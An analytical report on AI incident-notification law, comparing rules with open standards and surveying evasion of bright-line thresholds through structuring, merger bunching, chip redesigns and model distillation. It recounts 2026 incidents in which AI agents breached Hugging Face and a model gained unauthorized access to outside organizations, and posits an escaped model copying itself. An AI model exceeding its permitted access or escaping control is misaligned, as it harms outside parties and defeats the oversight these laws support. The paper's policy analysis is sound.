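In California, an uncontrolled model can cause up to a billion dollars in financial losses without creating a duty to report, provided that nobody is injured and the model doesn't deceive its developer. The dollar figure alone would leave unclear whether corrupted data counts toward the billion, but it probably does, because the legislature defined property to include intangible property.

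The ferry case shows that SB 53 doesn't cover every incident that exceeds its casualty threshold. The sixty serious injuries exceed the threshold, but steering badly is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. A prosecutor might argue that the developer had lost control of the system, and the statute doesn't define that phrase.

Europe's definition covers ordinary accidents and mid-sized damage better, because "serious" can include both, but it covers warning signs less well because it has no equivalent of the deception clause. Though vague, that clause is the only part of either statutory definition that can apply before any harm or legal breach has occurred.

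### What companies have filed

No public figures show how many reports California has received. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The emergency office must publish an anonymized summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of these summaries, lists none as filed. New York has no record yet either, because its RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

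Europe has at least one known disclosure of an AI security incident, and lawyers disagree about whether it was compulsory. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had been running in an internal evaluation. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts these events and argues that they show a need for better information-sharing requirements.

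OpenAI also told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the act required a report. The definitions leave room for both views. Nobody is known to have been injured, so the answer depends largely on whether the breach seriously harmed property, or whether a cybersecurity breach is enough on its own, as it is under the code. One of the models was also unreleased, so it also matters whether the act covers a model before its developer puts it on the market.

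In a second case, the RubyGems incident, OpenAI sent no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but the missing report could have left it uninformed if the incident had stayed secret.

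By October the AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. It did so after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

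The inquiry was still open in late November, more than a year after the reporting duty for general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

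## Why rare and varied emergencies favour standards

Lawyers can still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, partly because legislators left words such as "serious" for others to interpret. This made the law easier to write but harder for companies and officials to apply. Kaplow's economic analysis of rules and standards is largely about when that trade-off is worthwhile.

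### When a rule pays for itself

A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, as in Kaplow's water-pollution example. The drafters write the trigger once, but someone has to apply it every time the question comes up.

Write F for the cost of writing a clause, a for the cost of applying it once, and n for the number of times people apply it. The total cost is F + na, so a rule is cheaper overall when:

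n > (F_rule − F_standard) / (a_standard − a_rule)

Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 to apply, while a standard takes 10 to write and 10 to apply. (These numbers, like all the effort figures in this section, are invented.) The rule takes 90 more units to write but saves 9 each time it is applied, so the two break even after 10 applications, at 110 units each. After 20 applications, the rule has taken 120 units and the standard 210.

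Kaplow uses the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids as an example of a good subject for a rule. Many small businesses handle these fluids, few could work out the environmental effects themselves, and those that tried would repeat each other's research. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, detailed disposal rules might cover situations that never arise.

This calculation assumes that one rule can handle every event. Suppose officials make 60 assessments, of which 48 are spread evenly over four common types of event. The other 12 each involve a type that occurs only once.

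| Approach | Cost of writing | Cost of applying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for everything | 10 | 60 × 10 = 600 | 610 |
| Four rules for the common types, and a standard for the rest | 400 + 10 = 410 | 48 × 1 + 12 × 10 = 168 | 578 |
| A rule for each of the sixteen types | 1,600 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 1,660 |

Although 60 assessments is six times the break-even figure, writing a rule for every type costs nearly three times as much as relying on one standard. The mixed approach costs the least, but only by a small margin. The drafters need a standard for the rare types anyway, so each rule they add costs its full 100 and saves 9 per use, recovering its cost only on the twelfth use. Each common type comes up exactly 12 times. If each came up 11 times, the single standard would cost 570 and the mixed approach 574.

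The table leaves out the cost of wrong answers, which in an emergency could easily exceed the cost of deliberation. The formula can include this cost if *a* also covers the average cost of mistakes per use. If a rule's mistakes cost 9 units more per use than a standard's, the saving disappears, and the rule never breaks even, however often people use it. Varied emergencies make this more likely, because a rule tends to fit badly in situations its drafters didn't foresee. However, Kaplow expects people to comply more closely with rules, because they can more easily find out what a rule requires.

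### Whether anyone could know the numbers

Nobody is known to have measured these costs for a notification trigger, and Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, doubts that lawmakers could supply such figures for laws in general. They would have to estimate the costs of writing the rule, enforcing the standard and getting legal advice, the harm from an accident, and how likely accidents are when people know the law and when they don't. If lawmakers studied the subject enough to learn all this, they would also know what the rule should say, and might as well enact it.

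Posner thinks legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws instead. AI legislation seems to fit this description. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, list several laws and proposals that identify the most powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them. The same figure, 10^26, appears in a regulation proposed under the Biden administration, in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53. (Independent agreement on a good number would look the same, so this is only suggestive.)

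Posner accepts that such models can still draw attention to variables that matter, and the invented figures here serve only that purpose. They illustrate how frequent use favors rules and variety favors standards. The economic case for an open-ended AI trigger therefore depends on whether AI emergencies are rare and unlike one another, and on whether drafters have too little data to choose a sensible number.

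### Rare emergencies, frequent assessments

AI emergencies that threaten several countries are probably rare. But in Kaplow's analysis, the choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often people have to apply the clause, which can be very often even if hardly any cases reach a court. Officials apply a notification trigger every time they ask whether an event meets it, including when they conclude that it doesn't. In the hypothetical year from the first section, they assessed 1,000 events to find 20 that warranted notification. With the costs above, a rule would cost 1,100 that year and a standard 10,010.

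This calculation probably exaggerates the advantage of a rule, because most routine cases are easy under a standard too. An official can quickly decide that a ten-minute chatbot outage is not "significant transboundary harm". If the average assessment under the standard took 2 units instead of 10, a rule would save only 1 unit per use and need 90 uses to break even. Frequent assessments therefore favor a rule mainly when many of the cases are doubtful.

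Governments also have to interpret the trigger before any emergency, since each must tell its duty officers what to look for. They can copy a closed list into a manual, but an open phrase requires each government to write its own guidance. If 100 governments each spend 1 unit on the list or 10 on the phrase, the list saves 900 units, ten times the extra units spent writing it, even if no emergency ever occurs. Governments with few AI specialists are in much the same position as Kaplow's dry cleaners.

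Some governments wouldn't prepare at all. Posner's account of the model allows for people who would look up a rule but wouldn't research a standard, because the research takes too much effort. Such a government would save effort beforehand, but its officials wouldn't consider what "significant" means until the emergency.

Negotiators may give too little weight to all this. Kaplow, drawing on Diver, notes that regulators may care more about their own burdens than about those they create for others. Treaty negotiators do the work of writing the trigger, but duty officers in a hundred capitals do most of the work of applying it. Negotiators must also get many delegations to agree on any number, a difficulty that a single legislature doesn't face when it researches one. A treaty could therefore include an open phrase because it was easier to negotiate, even if a list would have required less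 work overall.

### How different AI emergencies are

A market panic, an influence campaign and an escaped model have little in common technically, but a single rule can cover all three if it doesn't depend on their differences. A threshold of 50 casualties, for example, applies whatever the cause. Drafters can therefore usually write one simple rule for varied events, but it may fit many of them badly. The casualty threshold would miss an escaped model that has not yet harmed anyone.

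Kaplow also warns that a large number of cases does not mean the same facts will recur. Courts hear many negligence disputes, but some involve circumstances nobody would have expected to occur even once. Officials could likewise assess hundreds of "AI incidents" a year without the difficult ones resembling each other.

There is some evidence that AI risks fall into recurring types. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, notes that developers often set thresholds for the same three groups of risk: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cybersecurity, and models that act autonomously. Actual events provide a little more evidence. In 2026, the EU's AI Office sent questions about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both involved models getting into other organizations' systems, so a single entry on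 a list could cover them.

Two incidents are too few to show a pattern, and what developers prepare for is weak evidence of what will go wrong. Summit participants themselves warned against groupthink and recommended reassessing these categories regularly. AI emergencies will probably include a few common types and a long tail of odd ones. In the invented example, this distribution slightly favoured a mixed approach, but handling the tail took fewer resources with a standard.

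### Too little data to set a number

Other industries set precise numerical limits on acceptable risk. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. American nuclear operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation, and France's limit is ten times stricter, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. These limits do not determine when a state must warn its neighbors, but they show what it can take to justify a number.

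Experts at the summit doubted that anyone could set similar limits for frontier AI. The systems are new and keep changing, data on past incidents is limited, and a general-purpose system can fail in many settings. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

This reply has some merit. A fleet of 100 reactors would need a century to accumulate 10,000 years of operation, so counting accidents alone could not have justified the American figure. Engineers can instead estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. But AI developers have no equally established method, and the OECD reports that uncertainty about how to model risk has led to different approaches to setting thresholds.

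Regulators sometimes choose a standard over a number even when they have good data. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, relies mainly on a standard. Operators must reduce risk to the lowest level that is economically and technically feasible, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

Drafters need less data to set a notification trigger than to set a limit on acceptable risk. A threshold such as "over 50 deaths or serious injuries" reflects a decision about how much harm should concern other states, not a prediction. Without data, however, drafters can't know how many events each possible trigger would catch. For example, they couldn't tell whether requiring states to report every unauthorized copy of a frontier model would produce five reports a year or five hundred.

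The main informational advantage of an open standard is that the official applying it knows the facts of the particular event. Officials might learn within hours, for example, whether the escaped model can still reach its developer's systems. But an official deciding whether a harm is "significant" has no better statistics than the drafters had, unless many years have passed.

Better data may arrive only after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan found that several high-risk industries introduced risk thresholds surprisingly late, often after an incident that harmed the public. The United States first introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major dams failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

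### Deliberating at the worst moment

The formula counts a unit of effort the same no matter when people spend it, which is clearly wrong for emergencies. Negotiators can debate one phrase for a week without harming anyone, but if officials debate it for six hours while a model is copying itself, other governments have six fewer hours to react.

Suppose that a unit of effort during an emergency counts as much as ten during negotiations. Applying the rule then takes the equivalent of 10 units of negotiating effort and applying the standard takes 100. The rule saves 90 units per use, so a single use makes up for the extra effort of writing it. If drafters can foresee a type of emergency, this is a good reason to settle in advance whether states must report it, even if they expect it only once.

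They can't do this for emergencies they don't foresee, and covering every conceivable one would be expensive. In the example above, 12 of the types came up once each, but the drafters would not have known in advance which 12. If they had to write rules for 200 possible types to be sure of including those 12, it would cost 20,000. Applying a standard to the 12 events would cost 1,200, even at the emergency rate. Time pressure therefore strengthens the case for listing foreseeable emergencies but does little to weaken the case for a standard that covers the rest.

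Court rulings can give a standard a firmer meaning, as in Korobkin's example of "habitable" apartments. But Kaplow points out that an important legal question can stay open for decades, and that an unclear law burdens people until a court sets a precedent. Waiting can be worthwhile if useful information arrives in the meantime, but courts often set precedents knowing little more than lawmakers knew at the start. The delay is a bigger problem when emergencies are rare and varied, because states make few decisions and those may not help with the next event.

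Kaplow suggests that commissioning a study may be a more efficient way to learn than waiting for a suitable case. For an AI treaty, the equivalent could be an exercise in which duty officers from several countries assess the same invented emergencies and agree on answers. The treaty's secretariat could then publish the cases and answers as worked examples.

### If AI applies the clause

Artificial intelligence could reduce many of these costs. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicted that lawmakers would eventually no longer need to choose between the two. Lawmakers would set a general goal, and machines would translate it into a vast number of simple commands, called micro-directives, for all possible situations. A duty officer might describe an event to such a system and receive the answer "notify" or "do not notify".

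Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* concludes instead that computing should favor standards. Standards can evolve as people apply them to new facts, but their application is uncertain. Better legal search and prediction reduce this uncertainty.

The two predictions differ mainly in which costs would fall. Suppose AI cuts the cost of applying each clause tenfold, to 0.1 for the rule and 1 for the standard. The rule then saves only 0.9 per use and needs 100 uses to break even, which favors standards. If AI also cuts the cost of writing each clause tenfold, the break-even point returns to 10 uses. Micro-directives go further, because they depend on machines being able to write a rule for almost every situation at negligible cost. Even 200 rules for rare emergencies would then be affordable.

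O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to monitor for security incidents, report them to regulators, and help regulators compare many versions of a proposed rule. But they doubt that compliance costs will fall almost to zero, because some tasks need human input or take a fixed amount of time. The human part of a notification may be the slowest, because software might compare an event with the treaty's wording in seconds, but a minister might want an hour to consider how neighboring governments will react.

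The evidence on whether AI can apply standards reliably is mixed. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT and human judges ruled on a technical question of jurisdiction. GPT applied the law without error under both a rule and a standard. The judges made errors under both, somewhat less often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rulings on a technical legal question with an agreed answer are much easier to score than judgments about whether an escaped model "may cause significant harm".

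*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that slight changes to a question's format could lead language models to very different interpretations of legal wording. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's, and the paper warns that interested parties could exploit this instability. A government that wanted to stay silent could rephrase its question until the model answered that no notification was required. Newer models may be more consistent, but the government would still choose which facts to enter.

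The treaty's secretariat could run the software instead, but a state would then have to disclose the facts to learn whether it was required to disclose them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a partial solution for companies, in which a regulator's AI system could give almost instant guidance and keep the information from human officials unless a dispute arose. Governments would have to trust that arrangement with secrets about their most advanced AI systems, which seems a lot to ask of rivals.

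O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", which would bring a regulation into force only once AI can cheaply handle compliance. Their sample clause, for a law on exporting dangerous models, requires a tool that can determine whether the law covers a model. The tool must wrongly include or exclude models no more than 1% of the time and cost at most $10,000 per evaluation. They concede that a duty could start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tool. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by using a standard until a tool is ready.

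The same error rates would be less impressive for emergencies. If only 2 events in 1,000 warranted notification, a tool with both error rates at 1% would produce about five needless alerts for every useful one. This accuracy would also be hard to confirm. Even if the tool made no mistakes in testing, testers would need about 300 known emergencies to be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1%. No such collection of real AI emergencies exists, so testers would have to invent most of the cases, and the tool could still fail on a type of emergency nobody had thought to invent.

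## How bright-line thresholds are evaded

The comparison of costs so far assumes that people look up a rule in order to follow it, but some do so to find out how to stay just outside it. A bright line, a threshold so clear that anyone can tell which side a case falls on, is as useful to them as to everybody else. The best-documented example comes from American banking.

### Three deposits of $9,000

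US banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A customer with $27,000 in cash could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three different days. This is called structuring, which means arranging or splitting conduct so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

Regulators respond partly by requiring banks to add cash transactions together. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Aggregation*, treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank. In an example from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, someone deposits $5,000 in one account and $6,000 in another later that day, and the bank has to treat the two as a single deposit of $11,000.

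But the adding up covers only one day at one bank, so it misses $9,000 a day for three days, or $9,000 at each of three banks. Congress covered those cases in 1986 by creating a separate offense that depends on motive. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, anyone who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a report can go to prison for up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 of takings every evening commits no offense, but a customer who makes the same deposits to avoid the report does, even if the money was earned legally.

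Motives are hard to prove. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had paid off a casino debt with checks bought at several banks for just under $10,000 each. Prosecutors had not shown that he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid bank reporting. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to prove that avoiding the reports was the purpose.

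The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. An inflation adjustment would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023. *H.R. 1799* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill to update the threshold, reached the full House in March 2026, and an amendment by Loudermilk (2026), in *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would have raised it to $30,000. In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that FinCEN had again left the threshold unchanged in a proposed rule. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported that FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might raise it. There is no sign that an increase has taken effect.

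In cash reporting, the bank must file the report, but the customer is the one trying to avoid it. The bank usually has little to gain from helping the customer, and it must also report customers whose behavior looks suspicious. Under an AI treaty, by contrast, a government that would rather not report an emergency is both the notifier and the evader.

### Mergers priced below the line

Company mergers are a closer match, because the merging firms have to send the notification themselves. In the United States, they must notify the antitrust authorities before completing a deal worth more than a threshold, which was $50 million in 2001 and now changes every year with national income.

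Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, examined 19,886 American deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They measured each deal's value relative to that year's notification threshold. If nobody were avoiding notification, the number of deals should change smoothly across the threshold. They found 176 deals in the $2.5 million band just below it, where they expected 121, and 96 in the band just above, where they expected 141. By another test, deals were about half as common immediately above the threshold as immediately below it.

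Economists call such a pile-up bunching. An innocent cause, such as a fondness for round numbers, is unlikely here. The bunching moved with the threshold each year, and in any given year there was none around the following year's threshold. There was also none among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt.

The contracts suggest how firms kept deals below the threshold. Deals just below it more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the acquired business performs. Because an earnout's value has to be estimated, firms have room to choose a figure that keeps the deal under the threshold. Buyers of private companies also paid lower premiums just below the threshold, and more often gave the target's chief executive a job afterward. The bunching came mostly from firms buying rivals, which are the deals antitrust officials most want to see.

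The effect is small in absolute terms, at 55 excess deals in 19 years, or about three a year. Kepler and colleagues think they have underestimated the avoidance, which is plausible because their method can't detect firms that keep their deals well below the threshold. They also report that the economist Thomas Wollmann found no bunching among mergers of kidney dialysis companies, and attributed this to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification. Antitrust authorities can still investigate a deal that nobody had to report, and can try to undo it years later.

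Another of Wollmann's findings may matter more for drafters. He estimated that after Congress raised the threshold from $15 million to $50 million, there were up to 324 more mergers a year between firms in the same industry. Most of these firms probably didn't have to manipulate anything, and could do deals they might not have attempted if they'd had to report them.

### Chips and models built to the limit

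People in these examples can get under a threshold in three ways, and some deals combine them. They can change what they do, as when a buyer actually pays less. They can split or relabel it, as the customer with $27,000 did. Or they can influence how somebody measures it, as with the value of an earnout.

AI hardware offers a clear case of changing the conduct. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of 600. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but fell outside the rule because it exchanged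 data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later slowed data exchange on its stronger H100 chip too, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the resulting H800s.

A year later the government dropped the condition about data exchange and added limits on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip. It did this partly so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. One of the new limits applied from a processing score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The H20 was much slower at processing than the H100 but had faster memory, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a license for the H20 as well.

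It's debatable whether any of this was evasion. Nvidia complied with the published limits, and governments publish limits so that companies know what they may sell. If Nvidia sells a chip with half the processing power, the rule has partly worked. The A800 is the better example of failure, because it kept most of the capability the rule was meant to deny.

Training compute thresholds have a similar weakness. California's reporting duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then use its outputs to train a smaller model with another 4 × 10^25, a process called distillation. The smaller model may do many tasks almost as well, but its own training is well under the limit. If the larger model's training counted too, the total would be 3.4 × 10^26, more than three times the limit. California's statute counts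 later fine-tuning and other modifications toward a model's total, but a developer could argue that a distilled model is a separate one.

A developer can also apply more computing when people use the model, and this computing doesn't count as training. If a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and picks the best answer, it uses about 100 times as much computing as one attempt would, and may match a larger model.

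An anti-avoidance clause like the one for cash deposits would do little here. Developers distill models mainly because small models are cheaper to run, so they could truthfully deny that they meant to evade the law. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, covered distilled models directly if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That closes most of the gap without requiring proof of motive, though it also gives developers another threshold to stay under.

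### Nobody chooses the size of an accident

The evidence on bunching applies well to the part of a trigger that determines which companies and models it covers. Developers make the choices that affect coverage months or years in advance, much as a merging firm can choose a price of $49 million or Nvidia can choose a processing score. The evidence applies much less to thresholds of harm, because a developer can't decide that its model will injure 49 people when it fails.

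After an accident, the conduct that led to it can't be changed, but officials can still decide how to count and classify the accident. Suppose, under the 50-casualty clause, that a faulty update reaches an AI system that sets drug doses in hospitals. It seriously injures 20 patients in one city on Monday, 20 in a second on Wednesday, and 20 in a third on Sunday.

| How officials count | Highest total | Must the state notify? |
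|---|---|---|
| Each city is a separate event | 20 | No |
| Events within 72 hours of each other are one event | 40 | No |
| All injuries from the same update are one event | 60 | Yes |
| The same, but leaving out ten patients who were already gravely ill | 50 | No |
| The three cities are in three countries, and each state counts only its own | 20 | No |

The clause doesn't settle which row is right. Officials who want to stay silent can make several respectable arguments for doing so, and some of those arguments might be correct. For example, it may be impossible to know for weeks whether a gravely ill patient would have deteriorated anyway. If 60 injuries are counted, disputing 10 of them is enough to avoid notifying, because the total has to exceed 50.

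The last row is the most awkward for a treaty because every government could count honestly and follow the clause, yet none would have to warn anyone about a fault that had injured 60 people in three countries.

Counts can vary widely even when nobody is trying to avoid a duty to report. For most of a year after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the official death toll was 64, which mostly covered deaths that doctors had certified as caused by the storm. The government raised it to 2,975 after researchers at George Washington University estimated how many more people had died than would normally be expected. Whether the storm crossed a treaty threshold of 1,000 deaths would have depended on the counting method, and the higher figure arrived far too late for an emergency notification.

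Property damage figures may be even easier to adjust. If an AI system destroys equipment that would cost $1.2 billion to replace but that its owner could have sold for $700 million, the damage exceeds a $1 billion limit when measured by replacement cost but not when measured by market value. The owner might prefer to claim the replacement cost from an insurer and report the market value to the regulator.

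Officials can also relabel an event. If a nurse approved each of the wrong doses, a health ministry might record 60 cases of human error and no AI incident. If somebody had tampered with the update, the ministry might call the event a cyberattack and send it to a different agency. These labels can be partly true, which makes them hard to challenge.

### Adding up linked events

Drafters could settle most of the table in advance with a counting rule. The rule might treat all harm from the same fault as one event, wherever the harm occurs, and include every case in which the AI system was a probable cause. This would make the hospital injuries notifiable, but only on Sunday, after the third group of patients had been harmed.

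The difficulty is deciding what links one event to another. Requiring "the same fault" fits the purpose well, but the hospitals might need weeks to find out that they shared one. Requiring "the same model" is easier to check but much too broad, because one model can be used in thousands of unrelated products. If those products together caused one serious injury a week, the total would pass 50 within a year, and a state would have to announce an emergency over 51 unconnected accidents. A short time limit would prevent that, but it would also keep the events on Wednesday and Sunday from being counted together.

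Banks find aggregation hard even though adding up dollars is much simpler than combining linked AI events. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify its aggregation requirements, and FinCEN agreed. Aggregation also makes a threshold easier to reach. American Banker's *It's time to do away with the obsolete currency transaction report*, an opinion piece, argues that regulators effectively lowered the $10,000 threshold in 1987 when they made banks combine cash transactions across the whole bank. An AI treaty that combined linked events might need a higher threshold to produce the same number of reports.

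A bank only has to combine the transactions it knows about, so a reluctant bank has a reason not to look hard for others. The same wording in a treaty would reward a government for keeping its health and cybersecurity agencies from sharing information. A clause could refer to what officials "know or could reasonably find out", but the word "reasonably" would bring a standard into the rule.

A treaty secretariat can't add up events of 20, 20 and 20 in three countries unless each government has reported its own event, even though that event is below the limit. Adding up across countries therefore requires a second, lower threshold for routine and probably confidential reports. Each state would have to send many more reports, and most of them would never be part of a total that reaches the limit.

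### Purpose clauses, extra measures and secret thresholds

An anti-avoidance clause in a treaty might forbid states from splitting up an event, or describing it in a particular way, in order to avoid notification. Between governments, the clause would be weaker than the American offense, which is backed by prosecutors and prison sentences, and other states would rarely see the internal discussions that revealed a government's purpose. But states could no longer defend themselves by saying they had followed the literal text, and a leaked memo about keeping the count below 50 would become evidence of a breach. The clause is more promising for companies, since national regulators can demand documents. If Wollmann's explanation of the dialysis mergers is right, legal risk alone can stop people from staying just under a threshold.

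Drafters can also use several measures, any one of which triggers notification. A state might have to notify after 50 casualties, $1 billion of damage, or harm in three countries. Someone trying to avoid notifying about the hospitals would then have to argue about the number of countries as well as the number of patients. The measures should be alternatives. The first chip rule required a chip to meet two measures, so the second one made the rule easier to avoid.

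Requiring notification when any one of several measures is met produces more false alarms. If a single measure wrongly catches 2% of minor events, it will produce about 20 needless alerts in a year with 980 minor events. Three such measures will produce about 58 if their errors are unrelated. Drafters still have to judge which measures are worth including.

Drafters could also leave people unable to predict how a law will apply to them. Kaplow remarks that when a law is meant to restrain fraud, such as tax evasion, greater specificity in advance can make it easier to evade. Uncertainty and complexity may then be desirable.

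A secret threshold might work for cash, if banks knew the figure and their customers didn't. A government could also give cloud companies a confidential figure for reporting customers who train very large models. But a treaty can't hide a threshold from the officials who have to apply it. A less drastic option is a threshold that can be changed at short notice. The U.S. Code allows the Treasury to order businesses in a particular area to report smaller cash transactions if it has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to prevent evasion. An international body with that power could lower the casualty limit for hospital software after the second city. But it would have to decide what counts as reasonable grounds, and governments may not want to let it make that decision.

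In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary of their research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart support supplementing the merger threshold with "a more subjective and contextual approach" to deals below it. This makes sense for mergers because the officials who would take that approach work for the antitrust authorities, not the merging firms.

The main weakness of Kaplow's remark when applied to a treaty is that a government that interprets its own duty to notify has no outside judge to fear. A taxpayer fears an uncertain law because a tax inspector or a court will eventually decide what it means.

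Evading a numerical threshold takes some work. The customer has to go to the bank three times, the merging firms have to rewrite their contract, and Nvidia had to sell a worse chip. But a health ministry required to report only "significant" harm can count all 60 patients and still conclude that the harm is not significant.

Evasion is also easier to detect when the threshold is a number. Kepler and colleagues could find 55 suspicious deals because they had a numerical reporting threshold and a list of mergers that included unreported ones. A similar list of AI accidents, compiled by journalists or insurers, might one day show suspiciously many events with 48 or 49 casualties. A standard such as "significant harm" provides no figure around which to look for a cluster.

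## Keeping numbers and lists up to date

A number can stop fitting its purpose even if nobody tries to get around it. It may cover more and more harmless cases as technology spreads, and dangerous cases may fall below it as technology becomes more efficient. Both are happening to training compute thresholds.

These thresholds decide only which developers and models a law covers, so officials couldn't use one to judge whether the escaped model is an emergency they should report. They are still the best evidence on using numbers in AI rules, because they are the only figures in AI law that have had time to become outdated and that outsiders can compare with a public record of models.

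### Two figures from 2023

The Biden administration introduced the figure of 10^26 operations in an executive order in October 2023. No model on the market had crossed it, according to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The most capable models of the time had used at most about 5 × 10^25, so a model above the line would have been a step into the unknown, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the figure in SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition. (New York dropped its separate test for distilled models in March 2026.)

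EU negotiators settled on a lower figure, 10^25, in December 2023. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above that figure has "high impact capabilities", and providers of models with those capabilities must report serious incidents.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It could estimate the training compute of 25 of the 33, and two of these, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. No full count since then is known. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

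Several governments want the EU to raise its threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for this in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, recommended 10^26. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) listed 10^25 as in force in September, and no revision is known to have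 followed by early December.

An outdated threshold probably does less damage in Europe than in California. European developers can try to show that a model above the threshold is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below it. In California, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

### How quickly a threshold ages

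*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a training threshold is effective only if models that developers can train below it remain harmless. Suppose a dangerous ability takes C operations to train, and lawmakers set the threshold at C. If better methods halve the requirement every h months, then after t months it takes only C / 2^(t/h). The threshold is then too high by a factor k = 2^(t/h). Solving for t gives the time until the threshold is k times too high:

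t = h × log₂(k)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models. The last column below applies each value to an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023.

| Halving time (h) | Threshold is twice too high after | Ten times too high after | Operations needed by December 2026 |
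|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 15 months | 3 × 10^23 |
| 8.4 months | 8.4 months | 28 months | 5 × 10^24 |
| 14.3 months | 14.3 months | 48 months | 2 × 10^25 |

On the central estimate, developers could now train a model with that ability and stay below even the EU's threshold.

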